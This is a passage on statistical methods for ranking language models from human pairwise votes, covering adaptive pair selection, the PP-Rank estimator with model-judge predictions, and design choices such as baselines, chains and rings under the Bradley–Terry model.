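With many systems, the evaluator also has to choose which ones people compare. Platforms such as Chatbot Arena may favour close rivals, new systems or the likely leaders. This puts votes where they are most useful, but it can distort the ranking. Real preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the fitted strengths give more weight to the pairs shown most often. A different choice of pairs can produce a different ranking from the same voters, however many votes the platform collects.

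*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* proposes PP-Rank to correct this. For each prompt, the platform records the probability with which it chose the pair of systems. PP-Rank divides the vote's contribution by that probability, so a vote on a pair with a 5% chance of being chosen counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair with a 50% chance. To reduce variance, it adds a model judge's predictions for prompts without votes, using a version of weighted prediction-powered inference.

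The main test used ten systems' responses to real prompts and the average score from ten model judges. A reward model simulated the votes. Each trial had 10,000 of these votes and another 30,000 prompts with only judge scores. The goal was to identify the best system with enough confidence to rule out the other nine.

| Choice of pairs | Uses the model judge | Trials that correctly certified the best system |
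|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 38% |
| Adaptive | No | 52% |
| Adaptive | Yes | 74% |

In a related test, the judge's predictions narrowed the confidence intervals for the systems' strengths by 19%, about as much as 50% more votes would. Even so, PP-Rank recovered the exact order of all ten systems in only 36% of trials, against 29% without the judge. Standard prediction-powered inference does not correct for the uneven choice of pairs. When the platform mostly showed the five leading systems, its 90% intervals for at least one difference between two systems essentially never contained the true value.

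The paper also reports a cost reduction of up to 53% in a fully synthetic experiment with four systems. Every method used 5,000 human votes, so the saving came from running the systems more cheaply, not from collecting fewer votes. The systems cost between $0.07 and $40 per million tokens, and an accurate judge let the platform show the expensive ones less often without losing precision. The full 53% required a judge that predicted the exact probability of each human preference. The saving was 41% when the judge's predictions correlated with that probability at 0.95, 14% at 0.71, and 0.2% with an uninformative judge.

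A good judge lets a platform collect human votes on a pair of systems less often, but not stop collecting them. The paper proves that if the chance of showing a pair shrinks towards zero while people's preferences on it remain noisy, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can keep improving at the usual rate, where four times the data halves the error. The judge's predictions can't replace the missing votes, because measuring the predictions' error on that pair requires human votes on it. Slower improvement is still possible. The result applies to platforms that run indefinitely and doesn't give the minimum number of votes for a single study.

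### The price of one more comparison

Comparing every pair of k systems takes k(k − 1)/2 judgements per prompt, while scoring each system takes k. Both methods take three judgements for three systems, but for eight systems, pairwise comparison takes 28 and scoring takes eight.

The time people need also depends on the rubric. Based on the lawyers' median times in JudgmentBench, comparing every pair takes less time than scoring for up to five systems, about the same time for six, and more time for seven or more. With a short scale instead of a long rubric, scoring would become quicker at a smaller number of systems.

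However, an evaluator rarely needs to compare every pair of systems on every prompt, because the Bradley–Terry model also uses indirect evidence. Suppose the company has eight systems of similar quality and can afford 2,800 comparisons, each on a different prompt. The table shows the standard error of a predicted win rate, in percentage points, for different ways of choosing the pairs.

| Design | Pairs of systems used | Best-measured pair | Worst-measured pair |
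|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | 28 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Ring: each system meets two neighbours | 8 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Every system meets one fixed baseline | 7 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Chain: A meets B, B meets C, and so on | 7 | 2.5 | 6.6 |

The chain does worst because errors add up along it. A baseline is convenient because each new system needs to be compared with only one other, but systems other than the baseline are then compared with each other only indirectly. The baseline should be about as good as the systems under test. If they all beat it 90% of the time, each comparison gives so little information that the evaluator needs nearly three times as many as with an evenly matched baseline.

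For a fixed number of judgements, it is best to cover all the pairs of systems and show each judge only one or a few random pairs per prompt. Measuring a single pair to within 2.5 points takes 400 comparisons. Measuring all 28 pairs separately would take 11,200, but with the shared model it takes only 2,800. Each further system adds about 400 comparisons, so the total grows with the number of systems, not the number of pairs.

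That saving depends on the Bradley–Terry model being roughly right. If A's advantage over B disappears against C because C is good at different things, indirect evidence will mislead. Using all the pairs lets the evaluator check the predicted win rates against the observed ones, which a chain or a single baseline doesn't allow because it has no spare comparisons.
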